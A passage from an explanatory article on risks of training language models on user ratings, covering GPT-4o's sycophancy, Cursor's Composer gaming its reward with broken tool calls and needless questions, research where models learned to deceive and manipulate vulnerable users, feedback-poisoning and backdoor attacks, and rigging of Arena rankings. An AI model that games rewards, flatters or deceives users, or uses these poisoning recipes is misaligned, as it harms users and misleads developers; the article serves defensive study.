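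OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had to weigh these impressions against encouraging numbers, and it chose to rely on the numbers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* attributes the decision to a desire for engagement, while OpenAI says it relied on the positive response from users.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This only partly fixed the problem, since the restored version also had problems with sycophancy, according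 to The Decoder.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, not just the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

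Both suspicions are plausible. Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54% when hearts were given a weight of 0.3. As for memory, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

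On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised several changes:

- to treat problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good
- to add sycophancy tests to its release process
- to give more weight to hands-on testing
- to let volunteers try some models before release
- to announce even small updates, with their known limitations

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That aim is sensible if the company can measure long-term satisfaction. Return visits are not an adequate measure, because HH had reportedly done well on them.

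### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, in a five-hour cycle, much faster than any that OpenAI or Meta described. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from conversations with the current version. Cursor then runs automated tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. Speed helps because users are reacting to the model that Cursor is training, or one very close to it, rather than an older one that behaves differently.

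Jackson and colleagues also report that latency, the time users spend waiting, fell 10.3% in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, alongside the small improvements in surviving edits and dissatisfied follow-ups. They give no margins of error, so it is hard to say how reliable these gains are.

Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding projects, as its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes for a later version. Training on real users is attractive because they are very hard to simulate. Models can also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake and try tricks there to earn a better reward.

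Cursor's model Composer also learned to game its training on real users. Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program, and Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a broken call scores better. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, and a real attempt would never average less than that.

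In a subtler trick, Composer increasingly asked the user questions when an edit looked risky. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a question could not. Developers do want an agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and write the code. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the rate of editing would have collapsed.

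Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to do and will be unhappy if the model cheats them, so the company learns from each hack what to fix.

Cursor's own two examples only partly support this. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but their annoyance could not affect the training while Cursor was discarding those training examples. Cursor caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring the editing rate.

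GPT-4o is a harder case for the argument. Real users tried the sycophantic version before launch and rated it well. The wider public exposed the problem only after OpenAI had released the model to everyone, and OpenAI recognised it on the Sunday, three days after the rollout began. In that time, a company retraining every five hours could have trained 14 more versions on the same misleading signal.

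The argument works best when users can check the result, as developers often can. Someone who asks whether to send their sister an angry letter, and is told they have every right to, may never learn that the advice was bad. Jackson and colleagues do include the crucial condition that the reward must capture what users really want, which neither OpenAI's reward nor Meta's hearts did.

### Singling out vulnerable users

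This kind of sycophancy affects all users to some degree, so a company has a fair chance of noticing it. A model that misbehaved with only a few users would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on ratings can produce such a model, at least with simulated users.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 128,000 opening situations, and used other language models to play the users and rate the replies. The assistant in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the assistant talked to the simulated users, and the researchers selected the conversations with the best and worst ratings. They then trained the assistant on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes well-rated replies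 more likely and badly rated ones less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it does not need two answers to the same question. The researchers repeated this process until the ratings stopped improving.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a bad habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
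| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user's enjoyment after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

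Not every user wants a therapist to encourage their gambling, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly rewarded sound advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement. The assistant could read a short profile of each user, and the minority's profiles contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage their bad habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the profiles didn't describe these users as gullible, as long as something else set them apart.

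Such a small group is enough because the assistant can treat its members differently without losing thumbs-up from the other users. Imagine 100 users, of whom 98 give a thumbs-up only to sound advice and 2 only to encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, and giving everyone encouragement earns 2. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart earns all 100 by giving each group the reply it likes.

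The remedies only partly worked. One mixed ordinary safety training into every round, but even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell very little. The model scored better on public safety tests, so it looked safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. The researchers tried several kinds of veto, including one based on written principles and one that counted vetoed replies as bad examples. These vetoes often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking experiment, the veto stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to discourage people from traveling instead, for example by wondering aloud about the weather in New York. Users have much less reason to complain about such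 a remark than about arriving at the airport without a ticket.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the damage. Even when all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the trained models often scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of the users did, the scores showed no difference. Williams and colleagues also let one model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer who trusted the reasoning would have been reassured.

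Simulated users cannot show how often real people reward harmful advice. A language model playing a gullible person only approximates one, and training may have exploited quirks that no real person has. The simulated users also rated every reply, whereas Meta's users gave hearts to one in a thousand. With ratings that rare, 2% of users might give too few for a model to learn from. Or lonely and dependent users might rate so often that their ratings make up much more than 2% of the total. The conversations were also short. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the training was too unstable to show much. They also concede that the setup for advice on harmful choices was unrealistic.

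*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings that real users gave to conversations with Claude. Users tended to rate conversations more favourably than average when the assistant risked undermining their own judgement or control. This does not prove that they preferred the harmful part, because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less harmful reply. But training on such ratings could easily reward the harmful behaviour.

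### Safeguards

Using several sources of reward helps prevent gaming only if they score the same answers and make different mistakes, so that a trick that works on one fails on another. Meta had good reward models for helpfulness and safety, but it applied them to different prompts from the ones it used for hearts.

Replacing users with an AI judge does not remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to show this effect, so the average set of instructions may do less harm.

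Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, penalising any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the invented example with the 62% preference, a penalty of 0.49 would cancel the raters' bias and keep agreement at 20%, however hard the developer trained the model. They cite earlier experiments which found that a similar penalty can reduce sycophancy, but have not yet tested their own version. The penalty depends on a detector that can recognise agreement, including polite agreement without the words "you're right", and a model in training may learn to evade the detector.

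A company that trains on user ratings should keep their weight low. At Meta, a weight of 0.1 reduced helpfulness much less than 0.3 did, though it still nearly tripled the goodbyes. Monitoring how far training has pushed the model may be more useful than setting the weight once. Nie and colleagues measure how often their reward model scores a new version's answers above the old version's. For their twelfth version, the figure was 70.7% on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. When they released that version, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. They now keep the figure below 65% and aim for 60%. These limits come from a few releases of one entertainment product, so another company would have to find its own. The limits also protect engagement, which may have little to do with whether users are better off.

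Cleaning up the reward does not always prevent unwanted changes in style. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model saw them, but the model being trained still went from an average of 0.2 emojis per answer to 0.48 within 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Developers therefore have to check what the model writes as well as what the reward model scores highly.

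A launch test for sycophancy should distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement, or developers may teach the model to be contrary. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 test messages that records whether each user's claim deserves correction. Their automated grader matched people's judgements in about 92% of cases. A company should run such a test with memory switched on, because a user profile can change the answers considerably. The test should also include messages from dependent or easily led users, because an average over all users could hide the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found.

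The test also needs to catch omissions. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a sycophantic model may leave out evidence against the user's view without ever saying that it agrees. Somebody must also have the authority to stop a launch when a model fails the test, even if the A/B results look excellent. OpenAI's testers had raised doubts about GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to good ratings.

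Delayed measures of benefit would catch some of what immediate ratings miss. Cursor already tracks whether its agent's edits survive. For advice, a company could ask a random sample of users some weeks later what they did and how it turned out. The answers would arrive far too slowly for a five-hour training cycle, but the company could use them to decide whether to keep using a model that learned from quick ratings. It could also use them to reverse a misleading reward. In the booking experiment, lying about the ticket earned a good rating because the user rated the assistant straight away. If asked after the day of the flight, the user would probably have given a different rating.

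## Users who plant false ratings to change a model

In feedback poisoning, somebody plants false ratings to mislead a model, which honest ratings can also do by accident. A fraudster might want an assistant to repeat a false story about a company's shares, and a hacker might want a coding agent to write programs that are easy to break into.

Ordinary users seem badly placed to change a model by planting false ratings. They choose what to ask and which button to click, but the model writes the answers. They cannot edit the training data, and they do not know which of their ratings the company will use. They seem able only to encourage the model to keep doing what it already does.

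### How selective rating changes a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, since revised), a study from MIT, showed that this can be enough. The attacker writes requests that the model is about equally likely to answer truly or falsely, then gives a thumbs-up to the model's false answers and a thumbs-down to its true ones, so that training reinforces the false ones.

Most of their experiments used KTO, the method for thumbs ratings that Williams and colleagues used with simulated users. KTO adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, averaged over all rated answers. For a single answer, it is:

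loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

- f is the rating: +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- r is ln(new probability of the answer / its probability before training), so it is positive if training has made the answer more likely.
- z measures how far the model's answers to this request have drifted overall.
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes.
- σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

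When training starts, r and z are both 0, so every answer has a loss of 0.5. Training reduces the loss by making answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely, whether or not they are true.

The even split matters because the attacker can reward the false answer only when it appears, and the more often it already appears, the less room training has to raise its probability. If the model gives the false answer with probability p, the average push towards that answer is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 1%. An attacker who can bring about an even split therefore gains about 25 times as much from each request as one who waits for a mistake the model makes 1% of the time.

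Using a stronger model does not seem to prevent this step. When Hillel and colleagues tried such requests on GPT-5, it gave the false answer 43% of the time, though they did not then train the model.

### What the planted ratings achieved

The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. One determined person could probably give 200 ratings in a day, although the Google developers in Nam and colleagues' study took nine weeks to give about that many.

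One of the false claims concerned the "wag", an animal that does not exist. The researchers made the model choose between a statement that treated wags as real and one that did not. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's requests had also included the question that other users would ask. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

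These figures are less alarming than they look, because a coin toss between two options would pick the false statement 50% of the time. The attack mostly left the model guessing. When the researchers asked what a wag was, the planted claim did not take hold, even with 5,000 training examples of which 40% were poisoned. It appeared in 16% of answers once the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, a share no real attacker is likely to reach with a large company's ratings. False financial news also failed to spread to open-ended answers at the smaller scales.

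Insecure code did spread. After only the usual 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's open-ended answers contained code that doesn't check whether it is connected to the genuine website, which can let an eavesdropper intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to override what it knows. This makes coding agents a more worrying target than models that answer encyclopaedic questions, since the insecure program still runs and its user may never look at the unsafe line.

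The attack's success also depends on the training method. Under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, the model chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice tests and produced it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but both rates are far below KTO's 51% and 65%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between choosing and writing answers, using a stronger attacker who could write the answers as well as rank them. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, models trained with DPO favoured the attacker's version in nearly all of those pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to answers they wrote freely.

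Hillel and colleagues did not test a commercial training pipeline. Companies train much larger models and usually combine ratings with other rewards. OpenAI, for example, also rewards correctness and safety, and those rewards might cancel a small push towards a false claim. The experiments show that an ordinary user's ratings can change a model, but not how many ratings it would take to change ChatGPT.

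### Whether honest users can drown out an attacker

A few dishonest ratings can change a model even when honest ones far outnumber them. Hillel and colleagues tested this with false financial headlines. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time in multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% without the poisoned examples. The high baseline suggests that the small model's answers about financial news were already uncertain, which may have made them easier to change.

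They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing in the same direction, while most honest ratings are about something else. A thumbs-up for a pasta recipe does nothing to correct a false claim about interest rates. The effect of an attack should therefore depend on how many honest people rate answers on the same subject. For example, if an attacker plants 100 ratings on a subject with 2,000 honest ones, the planted ratings make up about 5% of the total, but on an obscure subject with 20 honest ratings, they make up 83%.

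Some attacks do depend on the attacker's share of the data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a secret word that would unlock harmful answers to any request. They found this much harder than planting an ordinary backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Their attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned, so a company with many honest raters is well protected against it.

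An attacker may be able to change a model by submitting prompts, without rating anything. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) considers companies that collect users' prompts, have the model answer them and let a reward model score the answers. The attackers submit prompts that contain a chosen name and tend to produce toxic answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Training then makes the model more toxic when that name appears. Chen and colleagues tested attacks in which 1% of the prompts were malicious, and estimate that 2 to 10 people could supply that many.

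With 1% of prompts poisoned, Llama 2's answers were 26.5% more toxic with the name than without it under one method of choosing prompts, and 227% more toxic under another. But the second method's effect was only 36% with 5% of prompts poisoned and 56% with half poisoned. This erratic pattern makes the 227% figure hard to trust, but it doesn't show that a small share of poisoned prompts is harmless. The reward models were simple classifiers of toxicity or sentiment, which are probably easier to fool than a large company's reward models. Chen and colleagues also expect commercial models to reject many of the prompts, but no filter on ratings would stop this attack.

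False feedback can also change an assistant without retraining. Some developers use a prompt optimiser, a language model that reads a batch of requests, answers and scores, then rewrites the assistant's standing instructions to raise the scores. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who cannot change the real scores but writes fake ones into the requests, with high marks for harmful requests. The optimiser treats these as real feedback and rewrites the instructions so that the assistant refuses less.

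The researchers measured how often the assistant, based on GPT-4.1, complied with harmful test requests:

| What the optimiser received | Change in compliance, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, no fake scores | −2 |
| Harmful requests with fake scores | +23 |
| The same attack on 10% of requests, the rest mostly harmless | +10 |
| Harmful requests with fake scores, each request clearly marked off from the feedback | +7 |

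Reducing the poison by nine-tenths removed only a little over half of its effect. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once and reported the worst of 50 successive rewrites, so these differences are rough. Marking where each request begins and ends is still worth doing, because it takes almost no extra work and did not lower the helpfulness scores. It would not help if an attacker obtained the real scores. In tests of that case, compliance rose by 48 points with GPT-4.1 and 24 points with the newer GPT-5.1.

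### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

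Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the name with the task of continuing a list. Training on these alone associates German mainly with the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, so the name becomes the better clue. Clarke and colleagues propose a simple formula for how much of the behaviour the model picks up:

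L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q × n₂))

Here n₁ is the number of poisoned examples, n₂ the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to attribute the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 0.76. Adding 100,000 unrelated ones, with q = 0, leaves L at 0.03.

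Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on example answers, not on ratings, so their result does not show that honest thumbs-up ratings strengthen planted ones. The effect also needed a trigger, such as the name, and enough poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, the model began to learn the behaviour at about 500 poisoned ones. Still, the result suggests that training a test model on a suspicious batch of data alone may reveal nothing. It is safer to train one model on everything and another on everything except that batch, then compare them.

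### Helpers and trolls

Companies worried about malicious users long before they collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours online because trolls had led it to post offensive tweets, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts. When Meta released BlenderBot 3 in 2022, its researchers wanted to learn from the public but not from trolls. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of telling trolls from other users.

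They simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. To find false labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and had it predict the labels in the rest. A label was suspicious if it contradicted the prediction. They could then drop suspicious labels, drop every label from users with too many suspicious ones, or do both. Finally, they trained a classifier on what was left and measured its error rate on new messages:

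| Filter | Trolls who reverse most labels | Trolls who mark subtle abuse as safe | No trolls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 21% | 4% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 19% | 31% | 5% |
| Drop suspicious users | 23% | 38% | 6% |
| Drop both | 12% | 28% | 5% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 8% | 5% | 4% |

Checking each user's whole record as well as the individual label helped against trolls who reversed labels, because trolls tend to do it repeatedly. A filter that combined the two checks found 83% of the troll data, but only 54% of what it removed was troll data. Discarding so many honest labels did little harm here because one helper's labels were as good as another's. With real ratings, the discarded ones may come from people whose needs nobody else reports.

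The filters failed completely against trolls who submitted only subtle abuse and called it safe. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. The wag, the invented animal in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, poses the same difficulty, since honest users would have no reason to rate answers about it.

Methods that considered a user's other messages also did better in a test on 527 messages from real BlenderBot conversations. The test measured only how well the methods detected troll-like messages, not whether they could identify false ratings.

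### What each filter removes

A company that trains on ratings has several filters to choose from, and all of them remove some honest opinions. Imagine that it receives 10,000 ratings in a week (all the figures in this example are invented). They come from three groups:

- 4,700 typical users give two ratings each.
- 40 blind users who rely on screen readers give ten each, all thumbs-down for answers laid out as tables, which most sighted users like.
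- An attacker gives 200 ratings to promote a made-up fact.

The attacker may be careless, reusing one request from a single account, or careful, rewording it and spreading the ratings over 50 accounts.

The company could accept at most five ratings per account on any topic. It could keep only one rating from each set of near-identical requests, which in this example affects 300 ratings from typical users and 100 from screen-reader users. Or it could exclude anyone who disagrees with the majority more than half the time, which would exclude 3% of typical users and all 40 screen-reader users.

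| Filter | Typical users lose (of 9,400) | Screen-reader users lose (of 400) | Careless attacker loses (of 200) | Careful attacker loses (of 200) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap per account and topic | 0 | 200 | 195 | 0 |
| Near-duplicate removal | 300 | 100 | 199 | 0 |
| Exclusion for disagreement | 282 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The cap on ratings per account is the best first measure, because it stops the careless attacker and forces the careful one to pay for more accounts. It discards half of the screen-reader users' ratings, but still counts some from each of the 40 users. A second cap, on all ratings about an obscure topic, would limit the careful attacker too, although nobody knows what number would be safe. Companies that separate ratings from users' identities, as Anthropic and Google do, would need to apply the account cap before separating them.

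Removing near-duplicates is easier to evade. Hillel and colleagues tried several wordings of their attack, and the mixture worked about as well as a single wording or slightly better, so an attacker can vary the wording with little loss of effect. More sophisticated comparisons may not help. *DPOison-VL* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, tested filters that compare images by their internal features. These filters were poor at telling poisoned examples from clean ones.

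A more specific filter would ignore a rating if the answer merely repeats a claim that the user supplied. This would target the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, because the attacker has to put the false claim into the request. But it would also discard many ratings of proofreading, because a proofread text repeats most of what the user wrote. Hillel and colleagues did not test this or any other defence.

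Excluding people for disagreement has the worst result in the example. It excludes every screen-reader user and misses both attackers, because no majority has formed on a fact that only the attacker rates. It would do better against somebody who gives a thumbs-down to every good answer. Using an AI judge in place of the majority could throw away feedback that the company needs. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed a strong model pairs of revised answers, it often failed to pick the one that had fixed the user's complaint.

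### Weighting raters and tolerating errors

Instead of excluding unreliable raters, a company can give their ratings less weight. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) goes further and learns a trust value for each rater, which can be negative. In a Bradley-Terry model with such values, the probability that rater k prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A over B) = σ(trust of k × (reward of A − reward of B))

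A rater who usually agrees with the rewards learned so far gets a positive value, and one whose choices look random gets a value near zero. A rater who consistently disagrees gets a negative value, and the method counts each of their votes as a vote for the other answer. It can therefore extract useful information from a saboteur who reverses every choice.

The method could seriously harm the screen-reader users. If 90 of 100 raters prefer tables and the other 10, who need plain text, consistently choose it, a simple count gives tables 90% of the vote. But if the method assigns those 10 people negative trust, it counts their votes for plain text as votes for tables, which then appear to have unanimous support. The method assumes that everyone shares one underlying idea of a good answer, which is more reasonable for a robot's task than for page layout.

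Companies can reduce this risk by judging reliability only on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a program runs. They can then apply the weights to ratings of factual accuracy but not to matters of taste. An attacker could still build up a good record before planting false ratings, but having to do so would slow the attack.

Some training methods are designed to tolerate false labels without identifying who gave them. Ju and colleagues tested one that trains on a weighted average of the user's label and the model's own prediction. In an invented example, a user marks a message as safe (1), the model's predicted probability that it is safe is 0.2, and the weights are 0.8 for the label and 0.2 for the prediction. The training target is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. In the experiment, the method reduced the error rate from 31% to 24% against trolls who reversed labels, and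 did no harm when there were no trolls. Against trolls who marked subtle abuse as safe, the error rate stayed at 21%.

Methods like this handle random mistakes better than a coordinated campaign. In another invented example, 80% of honest voters prefer the correct answer to a question. If a random 10% of all votes are reversed, the correct answer still gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. But if an attacker adds 1,000 votes for the wrong answer to a question with only 50 honest votes, the correct answer's share falls to 40 / 1,050, or about 4%. The overall error rate can therefore be a poor guide to the damage.

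A company can sometimes avoid relying on ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that false ratings cannot enter training that scores several answers to each prompt by a fixed rule, such as whether a calculation is correct. This protection disappears if the reward comes from users' behaviour, as it does in Cursor's training, because an attacker can keep a bad edit as easily as click a rating button. Fixed rules also cannot judge qualities such as the tact of a condolence letter.

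### Checks before training and release

Monitoring may catch a campaign before it reaches the model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent that learns from ratings which flight providers users prefer. An attacker could gradually steer it towards chosen providers. The paper recommends recording how fast each source submits ratings and looking for sudden shifts within a group, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region. An airline's successful launch in that region might produce the same rise, so such an alert is a good reason to hold back the ratings until somebody has checked them, but not to delete them automatically.

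A company also needs to test the trained model, and general benchmarks are not enough. It cannot check every false claim that somebody might plant, but it can use its own data to narrow the search. An attacker's requests have to resemble the questions whose answers they hope to change, so the company can look for subjects on which a few accounts supply most of the ratings. It can then ask the old and new models open-ended questions about those subjects and compare the answers. For code, it can scan automatically for known insecure patterns, including the missing website check that Hillel and colleagues planted.

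Triggers make testing harder. The model that Clarke and colleagues trained would have passed any test that did not mention Michael. Test questions should therefore keep the names, formatting and odd phrases found in real requests, with private details replaced by equally specific substitutes. The company should also record which ratings went into each version of the model. If a test reveals a problem, the company can retrain without the suspicious ratings and see whether the problem goes away.

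## Rigging public rankings that depend on votes

People can make a model look better without changing it by casting dishonest votes in a public ranking such as Arena, where a high place brings publicity, customers and investment. A company can also climb the ranking without dishonest votes, by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best.

### How votes become a ranking

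Behind Arena's ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of winning a contest between two unnamed models depends only on the difference between their scores. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the formula on Arena's scale:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

If A leads B by 50 points, 10^(−50/400) is 0.75, so A should win 1 / 1.75 = 57% of their contests. Arena estimates the scores by finding the set that makes the votes it received most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

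In an invented example, A beats B in 570 of 1,000 contests, and B beats C in 640 of 1,000. Solving the formula for the lead gives 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses), which puts A 49 points ahead of B and B 100 points ahead of C. A is therefore 149 points ahead of C and should beat it 70% of the time, although the two have never been compared. Arena therefore doesn't have to collect thousands of votes on every possible pair of models, but a vote on B and C also changes A's lead over C.

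Votes reflect more than the quality of the answers. In 2026 Arena began to turn some ordinary chats into contests and count the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes favoured the left-hand answer, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its formula to correct for each bias, which it could do because both biases showed up across many voters. Dishonest votes are harder to correct for in this way because the people casting them try to look like everyone else.

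### Recognising a model by its answers

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how well hiding the models' names protects Arena's ranking. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models and trained simple classifiers on how often each word appeared. For most models, the classifiers could tell with over 95% accuracy whether an answer came from that model, given well-chosen prompts. Answer length alone gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking a model for its name also works, but Arena throws out votes from conversations that reveal it.

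The researchers then simulated an attack on a copy of the ranking, using about 1.7 million past votes. Their attacker voted for the target model whenever the classifier recognised it and otherwise left without voting. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes and about 206,000 interactions (prompts sent with or without a vote). The attacker voted only about once every 66 interactions because Arena chose the two models from more than a hundred, so the target rarely came up.

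Smaller gains took much less effort. Moving the same model from fifth to fourth took 322 votes and about 18,000 interactions. Near the bottom of the ranking, where models have fewer votes, 381 votes moved a model from 129th to 125th.

At the time, Arena knew of no attempt to rig its ranking. Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, reported some evidence of manipulation on RoboArena, a live ranking of AI systems that control robots. Pertsch also said that RoboArena's maintainers had taken steps to protect it.

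### Votes on other models

An attacker who waits for the target model to appear wastes most of their time. Min and colleagues showed that the attacker can instead use nearly every contest. If a rival is one place above the target, voting against the rival in any contest lowers the rival's score, so the target may overtake it without receiving a vote. Voting for a model that the target has often beaten also helps, because it raises that model's score and makes the target's wins over it count for more.

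In simulations where the attacker knew the models' names and cast 20,000 rigged votes, voting in every contest raised the target model by about 10 places on average, while voting only in contests that included the target raised it by 4. In another test, a model in 92nd place rose 5 or 6 places even though it never appeared in any of the attacker's contests.

Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a classifier to identify which models were answering. The target model rose 5 places on average when the attacker had the past votes, and 3 when the attacker had only the public scores. Most of the models in these tests ranked well below the top. Scores at those lower ranks are often so close that a small gain moves a model up several places.

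### Chosen prompts and extra entries

Attackers can rig a ranking without voting dishonestly. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of manipulation in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They allowed the attacker up to 10,000 votes or 10 extra entries in the ranking.

| Method | What the attacker does | Largest rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
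| Strategic voting | Votes for the target and, in other contests, in whatever way helps it | 20 places |
| Strategic prompting | Asks only the kind of question the target answers well | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enters copies of a model that the target beats more easily than its rivals do | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

These are the largest rises, and most models moved much less. Even with nomination and prompting combined, only nine models rose more than 10 places. The strategic voting results also assume that the attacker can tell which models are answering.

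Strategic prompting is particularly hard to police because every vote can be sincere. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place when Fleisig and colleagues added contests in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. A burst of Hungarian prompts would be easy to notice, but it could also come from a popular article in a Hungarian newspaper. The researchers repeated the experiment with less conspicuous categories, such as whether a prompt called for creativity or maths, and still moved models by up to 14 places.

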